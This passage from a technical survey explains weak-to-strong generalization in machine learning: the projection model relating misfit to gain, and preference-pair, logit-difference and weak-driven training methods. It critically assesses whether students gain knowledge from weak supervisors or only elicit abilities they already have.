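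The squared distance between two functions is their average squared difference over all inputs, $\lVert h-k\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}[(h(x)-k(x))^2]$. Two functions are orthogonal, the equivalent of perpendicular, if their product averages to zero. With enough inputs, training on labels $g$ finds the function in $S$ closest to $g$, called the projection of $g$ onto $S$.

Projection splits any function $h$ into a part inside the space, $h_\parallel$, and a remainder $h_\perp$ that is orthogonal to the space. By Pythagoras' theorem, $\lVert h\rVert^2 = \lVert h_\parallel\rVert^2 + \lVert h_\perp\rVert^2$. A student trained on $g$ learns $g_\parallel$ and discards $g_\perp$.

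Let $f$ be the truth and $g = f + e$ the supervisor's labels, so that $e$ is the supervisor's error. The student's gain over its supervisor then follows in four steps:

1. The supervisor's squared error is $\lVert e\rVert^2 = \lVert e_\parallel\rVert^2 + \lVert e_\perp\rVert^2$.
2. The student outputs $g_\parallel = f_\parallel + e_\parallel$, which differs from the truth by $e_\parallel - f_\perp$.
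3. These two parts are orthogonal, so the student's squared error is $\lVert e_\parallel\rVert^2 + \lVert f_\perp\rVert^2$.
4. Subtracting the student's error from the supervisor's leaves

$$\text{gain} = \lVert e_\perp\rVert^2 - \lVert f_\perp\rVert^2$$

The student inherits all of the supervisor's error that it can represent and loses the rest. It also loses the part of the truth that it can't represent, $f_\perp$. Training on true labels would give $f_\parallel$, with an error of $\lVert f_\perp\rVert^2$, so no supervisor can bring the student's average error below that.

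If the student can represent the truth, the performance gap recovered, calculated from squared errors, is $\lVert e_\perp\rVert^2 / \lVert e\rVert^2$. This is the share of the supervisor's error that the student can't represent, and it can be larger for a bad supervisor than for a good one. Li and Cai describe two cases in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5. The student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending only on whether most of the supervisors' error lies inside or outside the student's space.

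In this model, the student learns about the task only from the supervisor's labels, and it improves on the supervisor only because it fails to copy those labels exactly.

### Misfit and gain

The misfit is the distance between the trained student and its supervisor's labels, here $\lVert g_\perp\rVert^2$. Measuring it requires no true labels. If the student can represent the truth, every part of the supervisor's labels it fails to fit is error, so the gain equals the misfit.

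*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves a more general version, in which the student can choose from any convex set of functions, meaning one that contains every mixture of any two of its members. If the truth is in the set, the gain is at least the misfit. In the proof, the student's function is the one in the set closest to the labels. A small step from there towards the truth stays inside the set, so it can't bring the student closer to the labels. The directions from the student to the labels and to the truth must therefore be at least 90 degrees apart. Pythagoras' theorem then becomes an inequality, in which the squared distance between the labels and the truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each.

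If part of the truth lies outside the space, the gain formula can be rewritten by substituting $e_\perp = g_\perp - f_\perp$:

$$\text{gain} = \lVert g_\perp\rVert^2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[f\,g_\perp]$$

The first term is the misfit. The second term depends on whether the discarded part of the labels was correct, which we can check only with true labels. The student gains if that part was mostly wrong and loses if it was mostly right.

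Charikar and colleagues found that gain and misfit were almost equal in synthetic tests. They also trained a 12-layer transformer to predict properties of molecules, using 2-layer transformers as supervisors. Gain again rose with misfit. On one of the three datasets, they compared students trained by eight supervisors and predicted each student's error by subtracting the misfit from its supervisor's error. The student with the lowest predicted error (0.90) also had the lowest actual error (1.07). But all eight actual errors were higher than predicted, so the gain was always smaller than the misfit. The method is also of limited use because calculating a supervisor's error requires true labels, which could be used to measure the students' errors directly.

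When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models' roles, the misfit matched the student's shortfall relative to its supervisor rather than its gain. The supervisor's labels were now nearly correct, so most of what the student failed to fit was true. The same happened without a swap when both models had little pretraining data, because the outcome in this mathematical model depends on the quality of the networks' features, not their size. The 2-layer network learned better features than the 8-layer one, and the 8-layer network, trained on the 2-layer network's labels, was the less accurate of the two.

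*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification. The gain is now the fall in cross-entropy loss, and the misfit is the KL divergence with the student's distribution first, the reverse of the usual order. The student has to minimise this reversed divergence during training, and its possible outputs must form a convex set. An ordinary last layer with a softmax doesn't meet the second condition, because averaging the probabilities of two such classifiers usually gives probabilities that no single layer can produce. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore trained a weighted average of $k$ last layers, usually 100, which adds an error term that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$.

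Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested this with GPT-2 as the supervisor of larger GPT-2 models on four text tasks, and with AlexNet as the supervisor of stronger image models. Students with a larger misfit had a lower loss, but the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. They think this is largely because the students couldn't represent the truth, since even students trained on true labels had a substantial loss. When they measured the supervisor and the student against the predictions of the best student trained on true labels, instead of the labels themselves, gain and misfit agreed much better. This supports their explanation, but it also excludes from the test anything the supervisor might know that the student can't represent.

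### The same data in two different worlds

A small example by Li and Cai shows how much it can matter that a student cannot represent part of the truth. Every input has three properties, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student's only features are $u$ and $z$. The supervisor's labels are $g = 2u + z + v$, and a student trained on them outputs $2u + z$.

The truth is either $u/2 + v$ or $-(u/2 + v)$. Because $u$, $z$ and $v$ are orthogonal and each has an average square of 1, a squared error is the sum of the error's squared coefficients.

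| | Truth is $u/2 + v$ | Truth is $-(u/2 + v)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor minus truth | $1.5u + z$ | $2.5u + z + 2v$ |
| Supervisor's squared error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student minus truth | $1.5u + z - v$ | $2.5u + z + v$ |
| Student's squared error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Misfit | 1 | 1 |
| Gain | −1 | +3 |

In the first world, the supervisor is right about $v$, but the student can't store this information and so does worse than its supervisor. In the second world, the supervisor is wrong about $v$, and the student improves by dropping the mistake.

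The inputs, the supervisor's labels, the student's outputs and the misfit are the same in both worlds, so without true labels, no method can tell whether the student gained or lost with better than 50% accuracy in both. With true labels, one can estimate the missing term $\mathbb{E}[f\,g_\perp]$ by multiplying each true label by the part of the supervisor's label that the student discarded, here $v$, and averaging the products. If these two worlds are the only possibilities and the labels contain no noise, one labelled input is enough, because the product is always positive in the first world and negative in the second. In general, more labels are needed when the labels are noisier or the gain is closer to zero.

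A large gain also doesn't mean that the supervisor was a good choice. Li and Cai add a second supervisor, with labels $-2u + z - v$. In the first world, its squared error is 11.25 and its student's is 8.25, a gain of 3. The first supervisor's student has a squared error 1 higher than its supervisor's, but still only 4.25. The performance gap recovered, calculated from squared errors, is 29% for the worse student and −44% for the better one.

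Training on the average of the two supervisors' labels gives an error of 2.25 in either world, because their opposite mistakes about $u$ cancel. Both supervisors include the same mistaken $z$, which averaging can't remove.

### Knowledge that the student cannot represent

In the first world, the supervisor has complementary knowledge in a strict sense. It is right about $v$, and a student with these features can't learn $v$ even from true labels, so none of this knowledge reaches the student. If the student's features did include $v$, it would copy the supervisor exactly and its gain would be zero in both worlds. It would keep a correct $v$ in the first world and a wrong $v$ in the second, because the labels don't distinguish the two worlds.

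The example also shows that correct answers on particular inputs are poor evidence of transfer. In the first world, consider the quarter of inputs where $v$ equals $u$ and $z$ has the opposite sign. If $u$ is 1, the outputs are:

| | Output | Distance from truth |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1.5 | |
| Supervisor | 2 | 0.5 |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 1 | 0.5 |
| Student trained on true labels | 0.5 | 1 |

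On these inputs, the supervisor and its student are both closer to the truth than the student trained on true labels. But the supervisor's student has still learned nothing about $v$. It has learned the supervisor's mistakes about $u$ and $z$, which happen to make up for the missing $v$ on these inputs and make the student less accurate on all the others. In a comparison of individual answers like that of Goel and colleagues, this would look like knowledge passing from supervisor to student.

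### Noise in shared and separate features

The projection model assumes unlimited data. In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a supervisor learns from a limited number of noisy labels and therefore fits some of the noise. They assume that the supervisor and student can both represent the truth almost perfectly, so most of the error comes from this noise.

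Let $d_w$ and $d_s$ be the numbers of independent features that the supervisor and the student use, and $d_{s\wedge w}$ a measure of how many they share. The supervisor learns from $n$ true labels with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and then labels $N$ inputs for the student. If the features follow a normal distribution, the error caused by noise is

$$\text{supervisor:}\quad \frac{\sigma^2}{n-d_w-1}\, d_w$$

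$$\text{student:}\quad \frac{\sigma^2}{n-d_w-1}\Big(d_{s\wedge w} + \frac{d_s}{N}\,(d_w - d_{s\wedge w})\Big)$$

The student copies the supervisor's noise in the features they share, however many labels it gets. Noise in the supervisor's other features acts like random noise for the student and averages out as $N$ grows, so only the shared noise remains with unlimited labels, as in the projection model.

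Dong and colleagues used 200 features for the supervisor and 100 for the student in their synthetic tests. With 400 true labels and 1,000 labels from the supervisor, the formulas give these errors, as multiples of $\sigma^2$:

| | 10 shared features | 90 shared features |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Student trained by the supervisor | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Student trained on the 400 true labels | 0.33 | 0.33 |

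The student beats its supervisor in both cases, but with 90 shared features it would do better to learn directly from the 400 true labels. The simulations showed the same pattern, but they mostly tested how noise passes from one model to the other, because the target function varied so little that there was almost nothing to learn about the task. Its variance was only about 0.0003 (calculated from its definition), compared with 0.01 for the noise. When the noise was much smaller, the student could fail to beat its supervisor.

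Dong and colleagues also tested real image models on estimating ages from about 24,000 photographs of faces. The student was a version of CLIP, and the supervisors were ResNets of five sizes. The gains were again closely related to how many features the models used and shared.

In this theory, a supervisor with different features is useful because its mistakes are easier to average out, even if it knows nothing the student lacks. Dong and colleagues point out that their theory agrees with the correlation Goel and colleagues found between dissimilar mistakes and larger gains. This is a second reason, besides elicitation, to doubt that the correlation shows complementary knowledge.

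### Easy features from the supervisor, hard ones from pretraining

In two other accounts, the student combines something from its supervisor with something of its own. Moniri and Hassani use the example of holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. This takes vocabulary and grammar, which are easy to learn but specific to the language, and logical reasoning, which is hard to learn but useful for many tasks. A supervisor can learn the vocabulary and pass it on to a student that can already reason.

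Their model represents each skill as a direction in the space of inputs. The label is the sum of two functions, one of the input's position along an easy direction and one of its position along a hard direction. The easy function has a linear trend, so labels tend to rise or fall along its direction. The hard function has none. For example, $t^2 - 1$ is equally high on both sides of zero, so the trends on the two sides cancel. Training then proceeds as follows:

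1. The supervisor, a two-layer network with random parameters, takes one training step on true labels. Its first layer picks up the easy direction but not the hard one, because one step mainly detects linear trends.
2. The student starts with a first layer that already responds to the hard direction, which represents what it learned in pretraining.
3. The student takes one training step on the supervisor's labels. Its first layer now responds to both directions.

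Unlike in the projection model, the supervisor changes the student's features, so the student can represent more functions. The student learns the easy direction, which it didn't have before, but a student trained on true labels could learn it too, so this isn't complementary knowledge in the sense of Goel and colleagues. The theorem shows only that the first layer responds to both directions, not that the student makes smaller errors. The model assumes the student already has the hard skill, and Moniri and Hassani warn that the student can forget it if it trains for too long on the supervisor's labels.

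In the account by Shin and colleagues, the supervisor provides labels to a student that can detect a hard pattern. Some inputs contain both an easy pattern and the hard one, and the student learns from these overlapping inputs which label goes with the hard pattern. It can then classify inputs that contain only the hard pattern, on which the supervisor's labels are unreliable. How well this works depends on the number of overlapping inputs, not on the size of the whole dataset.

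In the projection model, this student would gain nothing. It can represent the easy pattern, so it could copy the supervisor exactly and ignore the hard pattern. Shin and colleagues' theorem avoids this result because it applies to students that usually give similar inputs the same answer, and it assumes that enough hard-only inputs are similar to correctly labelled overlapping ones. An exact copy of the supervisor would often give different answers to these similar inputs.

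In a synthetic test, Shin and colleagues started with 100 easy-only and 100 hard-only inputs and added overlapping inputs five at a time. Most of the student's improvement over its supervisor came on hard-only inputs, and the student was at first worse than the supervisor on easy-only inputs.

They also tested language models, with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 supervising the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 19 datasets. Real data doesn't come sorted by pattern, so they had to estimate the groups. They treated an input as hard-only if the supervisor was unsure about it. Among the others, they counted an input as overlapping if its features were similar to those of a hard-only input. Students generally did better with a higher share of overlapping inputs, sometimes almost as well as with true labels. When there were too few overlapping inputs, or they were poorly identified, a student could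 do worse than its supervisor. However, raising the share of overlapping inputs also removes hard-only inputs, whose labels are the least reliable, so cleaner labels could explain part of the improvement.

### Limits of the linear model

The projection formulas are exact only for squared error and a student that adjusts a linear last layer on fixed features. Moniri and Hassani report that Burns and colleagues found substantially larger gains when fine-tuning also changed the features. In that case, the space $S$ changes during training, and the student may become able to represent a property like $v$.

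The formula also fails when the student is regularized. Li and Cai give the example of a student that halves every label. If the truth is 1 and the supervisor's label is 2, the student outputs 1, which is correct, but with the true label it would output 0.5. Wrong labels can therefore work better than true ones if their errors cancel the student's bias.

Moniri and Hassani show that regularization can let a student outperform its weak supervisor even when both models have the same features and the student has no earlier knowledge to draw on. They used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. If the supervisor's penalty is too small, the supervisor overfits its noisy labels, and a student with a suitable penalty can correct for this. If the supervisor's penalty is at or above the best value, the student can't beat it in this way.

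For classification, even the extended theory predicts loss, not accuracy, and the two don't always improve together. It is also unclear how often in practice a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to its value for a student. In Li and Cai's simulations, the rank correlation between accuracy and value to the student was 0.70 when the supervisors' errors were spread evenly over all directions and 0.34 when the errors were concentrated in some directions. They leave open which case is closer to the errors of real models.

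## Learning from the difference between two weak models

In the projection model, a student copies every mistake of its supervisor that it can represent. But two weak models often share mistakes, and subtracting one model's outputs from the other's cancels whatever they have in common. Several recent methods train a strong student on this difference instead of training it to imitate a weak model. Here too, the student's gains could come from transferred knowledge or from elicitation.

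### Preferring a weak answer to a weaker one

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, used preference tuning, which trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same question. One answer in each pair counts as better (the chosen answer, $y_c$) and the other as worse (the rejected answer, $y_r$). If $q(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the student gives to answer $y$ for question $x$, the simplest preference loss is

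$$L = -\big(\log q(y_c \mid x) - \log q(y_r \mid x)\big)$$

The loss falls when the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The chosen answer only has to be better than the rejected one, even if both are poor. Geng and colleagues mostly trained their language models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which compares both probabilities with their values before training and updates the student less on pairs it already separates well.

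The first test of the idea used the number of bold headings per answer, which is easy to count. The student, Llama 3.2 3B, averaged 5.9 before training.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

Imitation reduced the student's use of bold headings towards the number in its examples, while training on preference pairs raised it far above that number. The student could already write bold headings, so the pairs only taught it to write more of them. The difference between two examples shows which way to change but not how far, so the student turned almost every word into a heading.

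The main experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model with 8 billion parameters that averages 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. Geng and colleagues took the chosen answers from one small model and the rejected answers from the next smaller model in the same family, without checking which answer was better. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, later rated the chosen answer better in 80.5% of pairs.

| Source of chosen answers | Its average score | Source of rejected answers | Its average score | Student afterwards |
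|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.5 | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.5 | Llama 3.2 1B | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 45.8 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 34.3 | 59.3 |

The best result is slightly above the 63.0 that the same student reached when trained on its developers' preference data. The developers generated that data with models of up to 72 billion parameters and used GPT-4o to pick the best answers.

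However, the small models were stronger than the student in some areas, which the average scores don't show. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with the student's 31.2, so it could have taught the student some mathematics. The pair of 1.5B and 0.5B models is a better test because the 1.5B model was no better than the student on ten of the 11 benchmarks. The student still improved by an average of 1.35 points on those ten.

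Another control is to reverse the pairs. Llama 3.1 8B's average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3 when it learned to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model, and fell to 63.2 when it learned the opposite preference. The effects are small, but preference tuning in general can't explain why they go in opposite directions. The student had written all the chosen answers in the first run itself, so the gain came from using its existing ability more reliably.

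Geng and colleagues also made 21 preference datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen models. Improving the chosen answers helped until they came from a model about as good as the student, but improving them further added little. If the student were mainly acquiring new knowledge, we would expect answers from a 72B model to help much more than answers from a 3B model. The result therefore favours elicitation, in which training draws out what the student already knows, although preference tuning may also be a poor way to teach new facts.

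A positive difference doesn't always improve the student. Training it to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse. The student became less likely to give either answer, and Geng and colleagues suspect it was learning to avoid answers better than its own.

### Why shared mistakes help

Geng and colleagues analysed a simple two-class classifier to explain why two poor teachers can give a useful signal. Each model corresponds to a direction in the space of inputs, and its error rate is the angle between its direction and the true one, divided by 180°. Models that are right 60% and 55% of the time are therefore 72° and 81° from the true direction, and a student that is right 80% of the time is 36° from it.

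When the two teachers agree on an input, the two terms of the preference loss cancel and the student learns nothing from it. When they disagree, the student moves towards the better teacher's label. On average, the student therefore moves along the difference between the teachers' directions,

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the parameters of the better and the worse teacher. The part of $v$ that points towards the truth is $\cos 72° - \cos 81°$, or about 0.15. It is positive whenever the chosen teacher is more accurate, even if both are much worse than the student.

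The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' mistakes, and it is smaller when those mistakes are more similar. If they are as similar as possible, they nearly cancel. In the example, this leaves $v$ 13.5° from the truth, and a classifier pointing along $v$ would be right 92.5% of the time. If the teachers' mistakes are unrelated, a classifier pointing along $v$ would be right only 53.5% of the time. A student with 80% accuracy, whose own mistakes are also unrelated to the teachers', could then reach about 80.05% at best, and would get worse if it trained for longer.

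It therefore helps if the two weak models make similar mistakes, whereas a single supervisor is most useful when its mistakes differ from the student's. This is a reason to take both answers from one model family, as Geng and colleagues did. They prove that most pairs of unequal teachers can improve a given student when there are many input dimensions, because the teachers' mistakes then rarely reinforce the student's. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a large improvement, and it holds only if training stops at the right time.

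### Adding the difference to the student's logits

*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* applies the same idea to individual tokens. It uses two small models, one better than the other, and a frozen copy of the student. Training repeats four steps:

1. The student writes an answer.
2. At each position in the answer, the frozen copy and the two small models compute their logits for the next token.
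3. The difference between the small models' logits is added to the frozen copy's logits to form a target.
4. The student's probabilities move towards this target.

With $z_0$ for the frozen copy's logits, $z^{+}$ and $z^{-}$ for those of the better and worse small models, and $q$ for the student's distribution, the target and the loss at each position are

$$p = \sigma\big(z_0 + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})\big), \qquad L = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

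The strength $\alpha$ was 1 for mathematics and 0.75 for code. In the most successful version, the two small models are the same model before and after reinforcement learning. Suppose the next token should be "8" and there are only three options.

| | "6" | "8" | "9" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model's logits before reinforcement learning | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Small model's logits afterwards | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
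| Difference | −0.5 | +1 | 0 |
| Frozen copy's logits | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Target logits at $\alpha = 1$ | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Small model's probabilities afterwards | 69% | 15% | 15% |
| Frozen copy's probabilities | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| Target probabilities | 25% | 69% | 6% |

All three models give "6" the highest probability, but the target gives "8" the highest, because reinforcement learning shifted the small model toward "8". Training the student to imitate the small model would have raised its probability of "6". However, the loss doesn't measure whether the shift was an improvement, so if reinforcement learning had made the small model worse at this position, the student would have learned the same change.

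The researchers tested the method on Qwen3-8B with four sets of competition mathematics problems and three sets of programming tasks. The table gives average accuracies.

| Small models compared | Subject | Worse model | Better model | Student before | Student imitating the better model | Student using the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B before and after reinforcement learning | mathematics | 14.9% | 48.8% | 17.0% | 46.5% | 51.8% |
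| | code | 54.8% | 61.5% | 57.6% | 58.7% | 60.9% |
| 0.6B and 4B | mathematics | 1.7% | 14.9% | 17.0% | | 23.0% |
| | code | 18.8% | 54.8% | 57.6% | | 58.8% |

In the first comparison, the better small model was smaller than the student but far more accurate. In the comparison of 0.6B and 4B models, both were less accurate than the student, which still gained 6.0 points in mathematics. Nearly half of that gain came from one competition, where the student's accuracy rose from 9.0% to 20.1%. When a 1.7B model replaced the 0.6B model, the gain was 4.7 points.

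A third version used a single 4B model, once with a hint containing the correct solution and once with a wrong hint. It added 1.4 points in mathematics and 1.1 in code, but the hints supplied correct answers that the small model didn't have.

The student seems to have mostly learned to use what it already knew. Qwen3-8B has a mode for reasoning at length before answering, which the researchers switched off, so it probably already had some of the methods it appeared to learn. Training it only on mathematics with the reinforcement-learning pair also raised its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 38.9% to 56.5%, though this training is unlikely to have taught it much science.

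The researchers also classified the 1% of tokens that the difference strengthened most. For the reinforcement-learning pair, 15.7% of these tokens were part of planning the solution, compared with 8.6% of all tokens. Another 24.0% were part of carrying it out, compared with 40.7% of all tokens. Training had changed how the small model planned solutions more than how it carried them out.

Some knowledge may still be transferred. Swapping the two small models, as Geng and colleagues did with their answer pairs, would at least show whether the gain depends on the direction of the difference.

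### Amplifying what a verifier supports

A program can check the final answer to many mathematics and programming problems. Reinforcement learning with such a verifier makes the tokens of successful answers more probable and those of unsuccessful ones less probable. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, use a small model to speed up this training. Their method works as follows at each token:

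1. The verifier's result gives a gradient $g$, which shows how far to raise or lower each token's logit.
2. A small model that has already been through reinforcement learning supplies a direction $d$, the change in its logits since before that training. Only the direction counts, so $d$ is scaled to length 1.
3. The part of $g$ that lies along $d$ is enlarged, and the rest stays the same:

$$\tilde g = g + \lambda\,(d \cdot g)\,d$$

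With $\lambda = 0.5$, the usual value, the part along $d$ grows by half. Take the three tokens from the example above, and suppose that the student wrote "8" in an answer that turned out to be correct. Without the small model, the changes to the logits of "6", "8" and "9" are in the ratio −0.57, +0.65 and −0.08. With it, they are −0.84, +0.99 and −0.14. If the answer was wrong, all the signs reverse, and the student moves away from "8" more strongly even though the small model had moved towards it. (Park and colleagues phase in the amplification of such opposing changes, because the student's early answers are less reliable.)

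The verifier determines whether a token becomes more or less probable. The small model affects only how fast that probability changes, so it has no effect when the verifier gives no gradient.

The table compares this method with others. The small teachers had about half as many parameters as their students. The puzzles cover four kinds of logic and number problems.

| | Mathematics | Puzzles | Code | Visual tool use |
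|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 38.7 | 44.7 | 38.2 | 67.7 |
| Student before training | 26.0 | 5.0 | 27.7 | 54.8 |
| Verifier only | 39.4 | 41.8 | 35.8 | 64.4 |
| Imitation only | 39.4 | 42.8 | 38.5 | 65.6 |
| Verifier and imitation | 44.0 | 44.4 | 36.3 | 64.7 |
| Reverse distillation | 51.9 | 55.2 | 40.1 | 67.5 |

The four trained rows are averages over five points during training, which favours methods that learn faster. The students also began well below their teachers, which had already trained on these tasks. Reverse distillation reached the teacher's level with 33% to 67% fewer updates than training with the verifier alone, but that figure excludes the updates needed to train the teacher.

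Park and colleagues also compared their method, reverse distillation, with two methods that use only the difference between the small models. On one mathematics test and two kinds of puzzle, reverse distillation averaged 60.8, and the verifier alone averaged 45.4. The method from *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* averaged 49.2. The method from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which treats the difference as a reward, averaged 37.8. These two methods had no verifier and used settings from their original papers, so the comparison mainly shows that checked answers are valuable.

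### Faster learning or new knowledge

Park and colleagues report that their students stay closer to models trained with the verifier alone than to their small teachers. They take this to mean that the teacher "accelerates rather than redirects" learning. But they compared only writing style, measuring 101 features of the students' answers to one set of mathematics problems, in five groups such as punctuation, connecting words and paragraph structure. A student could learn new mathematics from its teacher without adopting the teacher's writing style.

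The comparison students also started from the same model, so we would expect any method without direct imitation to leave their styles similar. A test for new knowledge would have to compare which problems the students solve. If the teacher only speeds up learning, a student trained for longer with the verifier alone should solve the same problems, apart from normal variation between runs.

Other results in the paper are better evidence for faster learning. The teacher had trained with the same kind of verifier and on the same data available to the student, so the student could in principle have discovered the same things itself. On Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, a teacher that solved only 29.0% of the puzzles helped its student reach about 88%, so the student can't have copied most of its solutions from the teacher. The teacher's direction also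 had less and less in common with the verifier's gradient as training went on.

The method can fail even when the teacher has something useful to pass on. In an experiment with a larger teacher (8B parameters), a student with 1.7B parameters gave mostly invalid answers to the same puzzles, so the verifier usually had no successes to reward. Reverse distillation left the student below 20%, while plain imitation of the teacher brought it to 40.5%.

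However, the small model can change where training ends as well as how fast it gets there. On a puzzle called Color Cube, the teacher had learned to write much shorter answers. Its student quickly did the same and stopped improving at 52.5%, below the result with the verifier alone. When Park and colleagues measured the teacher's change from a later point in its training, after most of the shortening, the student reached 89.5%. The difference between two versions of a model includes incidental habits, which the student can also learn. Park and colleagues prove that their method doesn't move the points where the gradient vanishes, but the proof assumes that each token's logits can change independently, which isn't true of a neural network.

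### Practising against an earlier version's mistakes

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-Driven Learning*, use a weak model to make the true labels more informative. As a model becomes confident, it gives wrong tokens very little probability, and the gradient that pushes them down becomes correspondingly small. An earlier version of the model is less sure and still finds some wrong tokens tempting. Chen and colleagues therefore train on a mixture of the two:

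1. They fine-tune a base model on true solutions. The result is the strong model, and the original base model is the weak one.
2. They select examples on which the strong model is unsure or the two models differ in confidence.
3. They average the two models' logits and compute the cross-entropy of the resulting probabilities with the true token.
4. Both models learn from this loss, but only the strong one is kept.

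Suppose the strong model's logits for the right token, a tempting wrong one and a third token are 5, 1 and 0, and the weak model's are 2, 2 and 0. The strong model alone gives the tempting token a probability of 1.8%, while the averaged logits (3.5, 1.5 and 0) give it 11.6%. The gradient that lowers the tempting token's logit equals this probability. The strong model receives only half of it, or 5.8%, because it contributes half of the average, but that is still about three times the gradient it would have received alone.

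The table gives average accuracy in mathematics after two epochs. The third column shows the best of four other training methods for each model.

| Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best alternative | Weak-driven learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64.2% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.9% | 70.8% | 72.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.4% | 55.1% | 56.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.7% | 52.1% | 54.1% |

These results come from single runs, but the method also came first on average in code and logic for all four models. On three mathematics tests with Qwen3-4B, selecting the examples alone raised the average from 54.4% to 56.3%, mixing the logits alone raised it to 58.2%, and doing both raised it to 59.9%.

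The weak model is unlikely to be a source of new knowledge, because it is the student's own starting point and the correct answers come from the labels. A comparison with a DPO-trained model fits this view. With one attempt per problem, the student trained with weak-driven learning scored 3.8 to 6.7 points higher on three mathematics tests, but with 64 attempts, the two models differed by only one problem on each test. Weak-driven learning made the student more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but hardly changed which problems it could solve at all.

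The student's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 65.8% to 68.8% when both models were trained, but fell from 65.8% to 63.2% when the weak model was frozen. This casts doubt on whether the weak model's mistakes are what helps, because a frozen model keeps making them. Freezing may hurt because the loss only rewards the mixture for being right, so the student can learn to compensate for the frozen model's errors, which doesn't help when it has to answer alone.

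Chen and colleagues also tried a weak model saved only 18 training steps before the strong one, and the student's scores on two tests fell to 48.4% and 74.2%. They attribute the drop to a lack of corrective signal, but that should have left the student near its starting scores of 65.8% and 85.2%. A simpler control would replace the weak model's logits with zeros. Averaging with zeros halves the strong model's logits, which is the same as training it at a temperature of 2. If that worked just as well, the student would need only a less confident version of its own predictions, not information from a weaker model.
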